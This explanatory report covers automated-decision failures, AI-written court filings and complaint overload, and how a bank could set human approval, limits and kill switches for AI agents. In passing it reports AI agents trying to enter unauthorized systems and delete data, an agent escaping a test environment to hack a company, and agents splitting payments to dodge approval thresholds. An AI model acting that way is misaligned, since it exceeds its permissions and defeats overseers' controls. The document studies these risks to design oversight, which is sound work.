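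When the agency finished its review in August 2017, it had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000 cases, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). None of the people in these cases had appealed, so a manager who judged MiDAS by its appeals would have found none of these errors, but could have expected to find about 14 by checking 20 of the files at random. Even if only 10% of the decisions had been wrong, a random sample of 20 would have had an 88% chance of containing at least one error.

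Cigna's PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a medical claim with the treatments the insurer accepts for it. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors could reject the mismatches without opening the patient's file. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds a case on more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take about 20 hours at that pace.

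Cigna disputes this account. It told Becker's that the reporters had their facts wrong (*Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*), and in court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). It also says that PxDx pays doctors faster, gives its medical directors more time for complex cases, and should not raise costs for patients who use in-network doctors. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, agreed in an OPB interview that the system approves some claims automatically, but said the investigation was about those Cigna denied.

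| System | Underlying fault | Share of decisions wrong | Time before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A rule with no legal basis | Every debt that rested on averaging alone | 4 years and 4 months |
| MiDAS | Missing data, and findings that no employee checked | 47.5% to 93%, depending on the cases reviewed | About 2 years until the agency promised staff checks, and nearly 4 until it finished its review |
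| Cigna's PxDx | Disputed | No public figure | Cigna has not accepted that there was an error |

Speed increased the number of wrong decisions in Australia and Michigan, but it was not the underlying cause. A clerk who averaged incomes by hand would have made the same errors in fewer cases. Slow correction caused much of the harm. Robodebt was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and nothing technical prevented the government from stopping it. Assuming the government raised debts at a steady rate, stopping then would have avoided about two-thirds of them.

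Speed matters more in Cigna's case because the complaint is that a doctor cannot judge medical need in 1.2 seconds. But that time doesn't show how many denials were wrong. In a letter to Cigna, a congressional committee cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but this was for a different type of denial, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't (ProPublica).

Most of the harm stayed with the clients of one institution. Robodebt gave tribunals and legal centres extra work, and the Senate committee found that it made many people less willing to deal with government services, but Australia's welfare system kept paying benefits. These were huge failures of single institutions, but they were not systemic. They would have become systemic if a supplier had sold the same faulty rule to twenty states.

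Correction also came too late to help many people. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022, nearly nine years after it began using MiDAS. According to the AI Incident Database, the state had acknowledged that the system accused about 40,000 people of fraud, but only about 8,100 were eligible for a share. Their shares averaged about $2,500 before legal fees.

### What carries over to generative AI

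An agency that uses a language model can mishandle errors in the same ways. It can require people to disprove a decision, treat each successful complaint as an isolated case, and assume that everyone who stays silent agrees. The bakery's bank would do this if six of the 120 seaside businesses it had wrongly refused complained, and six different employees each corrected one file.

Errors by a language model may be harder to trace. Australia could cancel all the averaged debts together because they came from one written rule. A language model can refuse two similar applicants for different stated reasons, and there may be no rule to search for. The bank therefore has to keep the model version, instructions and documents for each decision, so it can rerun the affected cases after someone finds a fault.

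The documented cases from 2026 are much smaller than Robodebt. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* report, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to obtain the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but left the offender's four-year sentence in place. The police removed the officer from frontline duty.

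In the other case, a senior lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, relied on a precedent that did not exist. The precedent apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to the *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two High Court judges called her explanation for the error "unsatisfactory".

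Each error was made by one person in one case, and came to light because the case went before judges. Speed mattered little beyond making a bad shortcut easy. But if a police force had put the officer's instruction into a template for victims' statements, every officer who used it would have distorted statements in the same way, and most of those statements would never have reached an appeal court.

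### Invented citations in court

Courts also receive a lot of AI-written material from outside. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early example, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They then gave the court what they claimed were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, records such cases in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The total has grown quickly:

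| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 690 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| November 2026 | 2,334 |

The two figures for 2025 come from *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest total and reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, so the title of the 2025 article is now out of date. Charlotin had found 117 cases from the fourth quarter by late November. At that pace the quarter would end at about 200, though he will probably find more cases from that quarter later.

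Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the decline. He doesn't consider invented citations a major problem, and his data support that view, since the 376 cases he found worldwide equal only 1% of the about 38,000 civil cases that American federal courts alone receive each quarter. He can count an invented citation only after a judge finds it, so many more must have gone unnoticed. But the number would have to be many times higher to threaten the courts' ability to work.

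Subtler errors could take up more of judges' time. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to learn that someone has misdescribed it. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports a similar warning from a legal scholar. The courts' work may therefore have eased less than the fall in invented citations suggests.

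### Claims that take longer to read than to write

The number and length of claims are a bigger burden than the fake citations in them. Writing a claim used to take enough effort to put some people off, and courts unintentionally relied on this. AI has removed much of that effort without reducing the work of reading a claim. According to Bot Mutiny, Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society of England and Wales, told the *Guardian* that three pages from a lawyer can become "a rambling 60 pages" from an AI. At two minutes a page, reading time would rise from six minutes to two hours.

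German social courts, where people can sue over benefits without a lawyer, report the same difficulty. Mixnews' *Немецкие суды захлестнула волна исков, подготовленных с помощью ИИ* (2026), citing the newspaper *Bild*, says that benefit disputes in Baden-Württemberg rose by 80% in a year. One judge received a claim of 4,500 pages. At two minutes a page, reading it would take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

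The most careful study of filings, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), examined about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs who represented themselves averaged 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. It was almost flat before the release, then rose by about 3 percentage points a year.

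The total number of cases rose by only 2.9%, but the number brought by people without lawyers rose by 55%, from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423. Judges often have to work out for themselves what these people are asking for.

It is harder to show that AI caused the increase. Cohen-Sasson could not observe who used AI, so he looked for signs of AI writing in 12,842 complaints from two areas of law where self-representation had risen sharply. After allowing for false positives, he estimated that 13.9% of freely written complaints since ChatGPT's release showed such signs. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with signs of AI, compared with 53.6% of the others, and people whose complaints showed these signs were no more likely to win. These associations don't establish that using AI affected the outcomes, because people with weak cases may be more likely to use it.

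The results are also a reason not to turn AI-written claims away, since nearly four in ten were not dismissed and many came from people who appeared to be suing for the first time. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal said that AI had raised issues of access to justice, but that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" for irrelevant filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

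Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, shows how overload can spread. It received just over 30,000 applications a year until 2023, according to the law firm Gadens, and 44,075 in 2024–25. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports almost the same number in the first ten months of 2025–26, or nearly 53,000 over the full year at that rate. The general manager called the situation "unsustainable".

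AI was not the only cause. The Commission also mentions tight budgets, several major cases, and a court ruling that led to about 1,400 extra decisions on whether it could hear a claim. New laws had also widened its powers. But HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* points out that most of the growth has been in traditional claims such as unfair dismissal, and the Commission's president links this growth to generative AI. The Commission's guidance, which Wolters Kluwer (2026) summarises, explains that AI gives people a step-by-step route and an assessment of their prospects, so fewer give up before applying. This is plausible, but the Commission had not finished its research on how many applicants use AI.

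Some of these disputes then move to another institution. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*, by researchers who keep their own database of AI-related cases, says that applications from people without lawyers have also soared in the Federal Court of Australia. Much of the increase is appeals by people who lost in lower courts or tribunals. This is contagion like that between banks, because one institution's output becomes another's workload. It is much slower than a bank run, but a backlog can last for years and delay people with good claims.

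British councils and other public bodies face a similar increase in complaints, with no extra budget. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* mentions a complaint of roughly 200 pages. Some organisations are considering word limits or templates, which would reduce the reading without stopping anyone from complaining. Others already use AI to summarise complaints, which saves time, but errors in the summaries can affect any complaint that staff decide without reading the original.

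### The curl project

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and a small team led by the Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg maintains it. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. During 2025 it received so many worthless AI-written reports that it closed the scheme at the end of January 2026. Stenberg wrote that disproving them sometimes took a long time and took "a serious mental toll" (LWN's *Stenberg*).

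The bounty's rules made this worse. They offered a reward for a correct report and charged nothing for a wrong one, which encouraged people to send many reports in the hope that one would be correct. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* says the developers themselves blamed the incentives.

Stenberg had tried milder measures first. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day (LWN). His experience is a warning for courts, which are now choosing similar rules. Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required parties to disclose and verify their use of AI (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*). Such a rule should work better in a tribunal, which knows who the parties are and can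 penalise them.

Closing the bounty stopped the junk reports, but the project was still overloaded. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that it was receiving more reports than before, and much better ones. By late May it was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and most were long and detailed (Willison, 2026, *The pressure*). About 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. At 30 reports a month, the project would have about five flaws to repair and 25 other credible reports to investigate and reject.

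In 2025 the team could blame a bad rule and careless senders, but in 2026 the reports were useful and there were too many for a few people to examine. An institution that filters out poor AI output may still lack the capacity to review the rest.

The curl team stopped accepting security reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Curl Project Pauses Bug Reports Amid AI Submission Overload*. The pause gave its members a rest but delayed reports of real flaws, which attackers could still use AI to look for. Many companies build curl into their products, so they shared that risk but had no control over how the team handled reports. The developers of Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel said they had seen the same rise in AI-assisted reports, and a bank that uses all of this software depends on every one of those teams to keep up with them.

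## Choosing which decisions need a person's approval first

The curl team could not examine every report in time, and the bakery's bank cannot fully review every loan memo. The bank's manager therefore has to decide which of an AI agent's actions need a person's approval first.

There are four main options. With prior approval, a person must agree before the system acts. With a fixed delay, the system sends notice of its planned action, waits a set time and goes ahead unless someone objects. With later review, a person checks decisions, or a random sample of them, after they have taken effect. With no review, nobody looks at individual cases, though the bank still counts them and answers complaints.

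Whether a bank has prior approval or only a fixed delay depends on what the software does when nobody responds. If a payment goes out automatically because no reviewer has answered within two hours, the bank has a fixed delay, even if its managers call it prior approval.

### Listing and rating the actions

The manager starts by listing everything the agent's permissions allow it to do, not just the tasks it was assigned. An agent that can write to the customer database may also be able to delete records from it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a large life insurer that found during testing that its AI agents could be manipulated and could try to enter systems they weren't authorized to use, and that one tried to delete data files.

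The manager then rates each action on four points:

- the harm that one error could do, to the customer and others as well as the bank
- how much of that harm the bank could undo, and how quickly
- how soon someone would notice the error if nobody reviewed the case
- how many other decisions the same fault could spoil, inside the bank and elsewhere.

For the bank's lending agent, the result might look like this:

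| Action | Harm from one error | Can the bank undo it? | Who would notice? | Could many fail together? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing document | Slight annoyance | Yes | The customer, at once | Yes, at little cost | No review |
| Refuse a £5,000 loan | The customer's plans fall through | Yes, if it finds out soon | Often nobody | Yes | Later review of a random sample |
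| Pay out a £5,000 loan | Up to £5,000 | Partly | The bank, after months | Yes | Later review of a random sample, and a limit on the total |
| Register a default with a credit bureau | Other lenders refuse the customer | Partly | The customer, if told | Yes | Fixed delay, with notice to the customer |
| Change the account that will receive a loan | The whole loan | Seldom | The customer, if told | Yes, in an attack | Fixed delay, with a message to the customer's existing phone number |
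| Pay out a £60,000 loan | Up to £60,000 | Partly | The bank, after months | Yes | Prior approval |
| Raise its own spending limit | No clear maximum | Perhaps not | Perhaps nobody | Yes | Prior approval by two people |

Many risk departments would score each point from 1 to 5 and add up the scores. The total can hide a serious problem if the other scores are low. Sending the deposit for a house to the wrong account might score 5 for harm, 5 for reversibility, and 1 for each of the other two points. An action that scores 3 on everything has the same total of 12 but needs much less protection.

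It is better to consider the following cases in order. If an error would do little harm, or the bank would quickly notice and undo it, the action needs no review. If the bank could undo much of the harm but would probably not notice it, staff should check a random sample of these actions. If the bank could not undo the harm but the customer could spot the mistake in time, it may be enough to notify the customer and delay the action. All other actions need prior approval. Any action that could go wrong many times at once also needs a limit on its combined total.

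A delay is useful only if someone who can recognise the error looks at the case while it waits. Holding a £60,000 loan overnight, for example, achieves nothing if nobody reads the file. That person can be the customer, who knows their own account number better than any reviewer and can check it without taking up staff time. British lenders already use a delay of this kind when they give customers at least 28 days' notice before registering a default.

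A random sample also has to be large enough to reveal a fault before the fault does too much damage. Suppose the agent pays out 1,000 small loans a day and an update makes 5% of them wrong. Reviewers check 30 loans a day and recognise 60% of the errors they see. They have a 60% chance of finding at least one error on the first day and an 84% chance by the end of the second, when the bank will have paid out about 100 bad loans.

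A loan needs a person's approval first if the review would prevent more loss than it costs. This is why a £60,000 loan needs prior approval and a £5,000 loan does not.

### When prior approval pays

Let *e* be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, *L* the average loss from a wrong decision, and *c* the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches. Let *R* be the cost of reviewing one decision and *D* the cost of delaying it.

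Without review, the bank expects to lose *eL* on each decision. With prior approval it expects to lose *e*(1 − *c*)*L*, because some errors still get through, and it also pays *R* + *D*. Prior approval is therefore cheaper when

*e* × *L* × *c* > *R* + *D*.

Suppose that the agent is wrong in 0.5% of decisions and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. A review costs £10 in staff time. The delay costs another £15, because 1% of customers who have to wait go to another lender and each of them would have brought the bank £1,500. The total is £25, so the threshold is

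£25 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6) ≈ £8,300.

In 10,000 decisions, reviewers would catch 30 of the 50 errors, at a total cost of £250,000. The bank would pay about £8,300 for each error caught, so prior approval is worthwhile only if the average error would have cost more.

The £8,300 threshold is the amount the bank would lose, not the size of the loan. If the bank normally recovers 60% of a loan that it should not have made, it loses 40%, so the threshold corresponds to a loan of about £20,800.

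The threshold is sensitive to all these assumptions:

| Change to the example | New threshold |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 30% of errors instead of 60% | £16,700 |
| The agent is wrong in 2% of decisions | £2,100 |
| The agent is wrong in 0.1% of decisions | £41,700 |
| The delay costs £90 instead of £15 | £33,300 |

The bank can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, and the error rate by carefully checking a random sample. It should estimate both separately for each kind of case. If the agent is wrong about 3% of seasonal businesses, the approval threshold for their loans is only about £1,400, so the bakery's loan might need approval even if a dentist's loan of the same size would not.

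Reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of them, and each of these mistakes costs £500, prior approval costs about £5 more per case and the threshold rises to about £10,000.

Besides requiring prior approval or skipping review, the bank can have staff review decisions afterwards. Nobody has to wait for this review, but it saves only the fraction *r* of the loss that the bank can still undo. Reviewing every case afterwards is worthwhile when *e* × *c* × *r* × *L* is more than *R*. Prior approval is better than later review when the extra loss it prevents, *e* × *c* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, is more than *D*.

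If the bank can undo 70% of the harm, these formulas give thresholds of about £4,800 and £16,700. Below £4,800, staff need to review only a random sample of cases afterwards. Between the two thresholds, they should review every case afterwards, and above £16,700 they should approve each case first. If the bank can't undo any of the harm, reviewing cases afterwards recovers no money, and the threshold for prior approval goes back to £8,300. Checking a sample afterwards can still reveal a fault before it affects more cases.

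### When one fault affects many decisions

The rule uses averages, which can hide rare, very large losses. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day and the bank loses £2,000 on each wrong one. That loss is well below £8,300, so the payments go out without approval. If 0.5% are wrong, the bank might lose £10,000 a day on five bad payments, which it can plan for. But the same average could come from 199 days without an error and one day when a faulty update makes all 1,000 payments wrong and the bank loses £2 million.

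Approving every payment beforehand would be a poor solution. It would cost £25,000 a day, or £5 million over the 200 days, to prevent a loss of at most £2 million. A limit on the total is much cheaper. The bank can set it with a simple division:

*largest loss it can bear from one fault* ÷ *loss on each wrong payment*.

If the bank can bear a loss of £500,000, the limit is 250 payments, after which the agent has to stop until staff have checked a random 20 of them. This happens four times a day, so the 80 reviews cost £800. The bank also has to accept the four interruptions, each of which would last about 33 minutes if six reviewers spent 10 minutes on each case.

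If every payment is wrong, the reviewers are almost certain to notice, and the loss stops at £500,000. If only 5% are wrong, 250 payments would lose only about £25,000, and the reviewers have a 46% chance of noticing the fault at the first check and a 91% chance by the end of the day.

These chances hold only if the reviewers can recognise the fault. The 60% catch rate is an average over many kinds of error, and an error that looks convincing to reviewers could pass all 80 reviews. The bank therefore still needs to rerun its old cases after each update.

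The limit has to cover everything the same fault could affect. If five agents use the same model, they should share one limit of 250 payments instead of having 250 each. The limit should also apply to any 24-hour period, because an agent could use up a limit that resets at midnight twice within a few minutes. A separate limit for each recipient prevents an agent from splitting a £20,000 payment into three to stay below the approval threshold. An agent might do this just because small payments go through faster.

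### When other firms bear the loss

A firm that counts only its own losses when applying the rule will also require prior approval for too few decisions if its errors harm others. Suppose a mistaken sale of airline shares would cost the fund £5,000, but would also lower the share price and force other funds to sell, costing them £40,000. The fund would let the agent sell without approval if it counted only its own loss, even though counting the full £45,000 would put the sale far above the threshold.

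The fund has little commercial reason to consider other firms' losses, so a regulator or an exchange may have to set the limit. A fixed amount is safer than a share of the market's trading volume, because a volume-based limit let the selling program speed up in the 2010 flash crash.

Limits on each fund's sales do not control how much the funds sell in total. If ten funds may each sell £50 million of airline shares in an hour, they can sell £500 million between them without breaking any limit. Only someone who can see all the funds' orders could limit the total.

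### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final guidance on AI for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It contains 12 practices, which DIGIT lists. Four concern the whole firm and call for its leaders to align AI with its strategy, assign clear responsibilities, include AI in normal risk management with proper records, and adapt as the technology changes.

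The other eight apply to particular uses of AI. A firm should assess the risks of each use, select suitable technology, keep its data accurate and secure, understand how the system reaches its results, test its performance, and provide human oversight. It should also protect the system from cyberattacks and manage its dependence on suppliers. The practices are voluntary, and the FSB expects firms to do more when they are large or the use is critical.

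The FSB's tenth practice, on human oversight, is the most relevant to prior approval. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the FSB bases the level of oversight on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is. The FSB also proposes that firms define specific conditions in which an agent must get a person's approval.

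The June draft, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), explains how this could work. The FSB considered oversight meaningful only if people had enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It described six common forms:

| Form of oversight | What people do | The FSB's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
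| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer becomes frustrated |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps them to monitor | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Overseeing agents |
| Kill switch | Stop the AI or reduce what it can do | Disabling trading algorithms |
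| Contestability | Hear appeals from people whom a decision affects | Reconsidering a refused loan |

The insurance example is a good use of prior approval, but Cigna's doctors also signed off denials, spending about a second on each. A firm therefore has to give its reviewers authority and also check that they do the work. The FSB's draft suggested investigating people who always approve an agent's recommendations, and people who override them so often that the agent may be at fault. The FSB's list, which was not meant to be complete, does not include a fixed delay with a notice to the customer.

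The draft recommended prohibiting agents from taking some actions and requiring approval for others, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original task. If an agent handles money, a firm could require one or two people to approve payments above a certain value, or have a person make the payments so that the agent has no direct access to the payment system. The draft didn't specify that value, but a firm can work it out using the approval rule.

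CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version. The FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for approval.

A trigger needs to be a condition that software can test before the agent acts. The bank's triggers might include:

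- a possible loss above £8,300, or £1,400 for a seasonal business
- a payment to someone the bank has never paid before
- the use of a tool that this task does not normally need
- a low confidence score from the model, if the bank has found that such cases really do contain more errors.

Software separate from the agent should apply these triggers, because whatever makes the agent misread the accounts may also make it misjudge the risk. A bank also should not rely on written instructions to keep an agent within its limits. CNA notes that in July an AI agent from OpenAI escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

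The FSB also removed its June recommendation that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final guidance, it instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially when they get new tools or prompts.

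A bank might let a new employee approve loans of up to £5,000 and raise the limit after a good year, because the employee will still be much the same person. But an agent's good record may be a poor guide to how it will perform after its supplier updates the model. Copies of an agent also share its mistakes, while a hundred employees would rarely all make the same ones.

Some controls used for staff are also useful for agents. The June draft recommended giving each agent its own identifier and only the access it needs for its task. But whenever the bank changes an agent's model, tools or instructions, it should rate the agent's actions again and require more approvals until it has checked a new sample of them.

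### The industry's response and the cost of delay

The FSB invited comments on the draft until 22 July. Its *Summary of document history* (2026) includes responses from banking associations in the United States, Germany and Spain. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed the draft and broadly agreed with the practices, but wanted them to remain proportionate and principles-based rather than become prescriptive.

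GFMA addressed its letter to Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who chairs the FSB committee responsible for this work. She had already taken a similar position, that low-risk uses of AI should get lighter regulation (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

The draft also had support from outside the industry. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the practices comprehensive and generally clear. It wanted the FSB to acknowledge wider economic risks too, including that AI spending could crowd out lending to other businesses.

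GFMA is right that approval should be proportionate, because too much of it can increase losses. Suppose the bank's agent makes 50 decisions a day that could each lose £50,000, and 350 that could each lose £3,000. The rule requires approval only for the 50 large ones. A cautious manager adds the other 350, so the six reviewers have 400 cases a day but can properly examine only 288 in eight hours. They hurry, and the share of bad decisions they catch falls from 60% to 40%.

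On average, the reviewers now prevent £2,100 of losses a day on the small decisions but miss an extra £2,500 on the large ones. The bank therefore loses £400 more a day, and it also pays £8,750 a day for the extra reviews and delays. To avoid this, the manager has to choose the threshold and the number of reviewers together.

But a firm can use proportionality as an excuse for too little control. It could call each £2,000 payment low-risk and still lose £2 million in a day. It should therefore judge an action by both the harm from a single error and the total harm that one fault could do before anyone stops it.

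Delay is especially damaging when the agent's action is meant to prevent harm. If a fraud system has to wait ten minutes for permission to block a stolen card, the thief has ten more minutes to use it. The bank can let the system block the card at once and have a person decide whether to unblock it. Protective actions still need a total limit, in case of false alarms.

According to PYMNTS, the FSB asks firms in its final report to consider the risks of not adopting AI, including a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats.

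### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret its results. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, and to stop the system.

Article 14 does not specify which decisions need prior approval, with one main exception. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where applying it would be disproportionate.

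The high-risk uses include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding who can receive public benefits, and helping judges interpret the law. The entry on credit covers people rather than companies, so it would probably apply to the bakery only if the baker were a sole trader. Share trading and ordinary payments are not on the list, so Article 14 does not cover some of the actions that could spread harm fastest through the financial system.

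Companies must comply by 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original deadlines were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them.

### American guidance on model risk

American banks have long followed official guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. In the best-known version, issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to keep a list of their models and have people who did not build them test whether they work.

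The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance is nonbinding and mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and older kinds of machine learning, but the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. They expect banks to apply their general risk management to these systems, and planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

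| | FSB's final guidance | Article 14 of the AI Act | US model-risk guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding for high-risk uses | Not binding |
| Covers generative AI and agents | Yes | Yes, if the use is high-risk | No |
| Date | Published October 2026 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Issued April 2026 |
| Prior approval | Firms set risk-based triggers | Two people confirm most remote biometric matches | No rule for AI agents |

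The exclusion in the American guidance can leave part of a loan decision uncovered. If a large American bank uses a conventional model to score a bakery, the guidance covers that model but not the language model that reads the bakery's accounts and supplies the figures. One wrong turnover figure could make the score wrong, so the bank should test the two models together.

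## Limiting and stopping automated action

A bank that tests its models carefully will still miss some faults. The damage from a missed fault depends on how quickly it causes harm and how long the bank takes to stop it:

*loss* = *loss per minute* × *time to stop*.

The time to stop runs from the start of an error to the end of its effects, including the time needed to detect the error, decide to act and halt the system. Limits on an agent reduce the loss per minute, while alarms, clear authority and working switches shorten the time to stop. A manager can estimate both the loss per minute and the time to stop before anything goes wrong.

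### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to software that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install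 the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From 8:01 on the morning of the failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders for shares that customers had already received. It made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

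If its losses accrued evenly, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. Acting on the emails before 9:30 could have prevented the loss entirely.

Knight probably did not lose money at an even rate. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. The SEC does not say when this happened. If it happened after 20 minutes and multiplied the rate of loss by eight, Knight would have lost only about $10 million in the first five minutes. Whether or not the rate was even, a quick stop would have prevented most of the loss.

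Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, so they spent little of the 45 minutes detecting the problem. But their monitoring screen did not show Knight's limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

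Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to the router. The positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so a connected limit would have stopped the router in about a second. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped it after 81 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million.

Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. But the failure was not systemic, since the market as a whole kept working.

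### Four ways to restrain an agent

A firm can restrain an agent by setting limits, pausing it automatically, revoking its permissions or shutting it down completely. The table lists these measures from mildest to most severe and shows one way the bakery's bank could divide authority over them.

| Tool | What it does | Who may use it | How to rehearse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on rate and total value | Cap the number of actions and the money involved | Risk managers set them and software applies them; two people must agree to raise one | Send test payments above each limit and check that the system rejects them |
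| Automatic pause | Holds new actions until someone has looked | Software, or any employee on duty | Give a copy of the agent abnormal cases and time the staff's response |
| Loss of permissions | Removes access to payments or records, while the agent can still read and draft | The duty manager, without asking anyone | Withdraw one agent's access in a quiet hour and look for other routes it could use |
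| Full shutdown | Stops every copy of the agent and cancels pending actions | A named senior manager, or a deputy who is always reachable | Switch the agent off for half a day and do the work by hand |

The bank's payment agent normally makes about two payments a minute. Suppose a faulty update makes every payment wrong, at a cost of £2,000 each. The bank loses £120,000 a minute if the agent can send 60 payments a minute, but £10,000 a minute if it is limited to five. The approval rules' limit of 250 payments would cap the loss at £500,000 in both cases, but the agent would take 50 minutes to reach that limit at the slower rate, instead of about four at the faster one. If staff can stop the agent within 30 minutes, the slower rate keeps the loss to at most £300,000.

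American brokers with direct access to exchanges already have to use limits. Under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, which has applied since July 2011, their controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as duplicates and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

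When Knight reviewed its controls, its staff listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In a better review, staff start with the possible failures and identify which control would stop each one.

An automatic pause needs a condition that software can check. The SEC suggested that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A bank can similarly pause its agent if the payments going out exceed the loans it has approved. Suppose each pause costs £2,000 in staff time and late payments, and a pause during a real fault prevents £300,000 in losses (30 minutes at £10,000 a minute). Pausing then breaks even if one alarm in 150 is real. But staff who see several false alarms a week may start clearing alarms without checking them, so in practice the bank needs a much higher share of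 real alarms.

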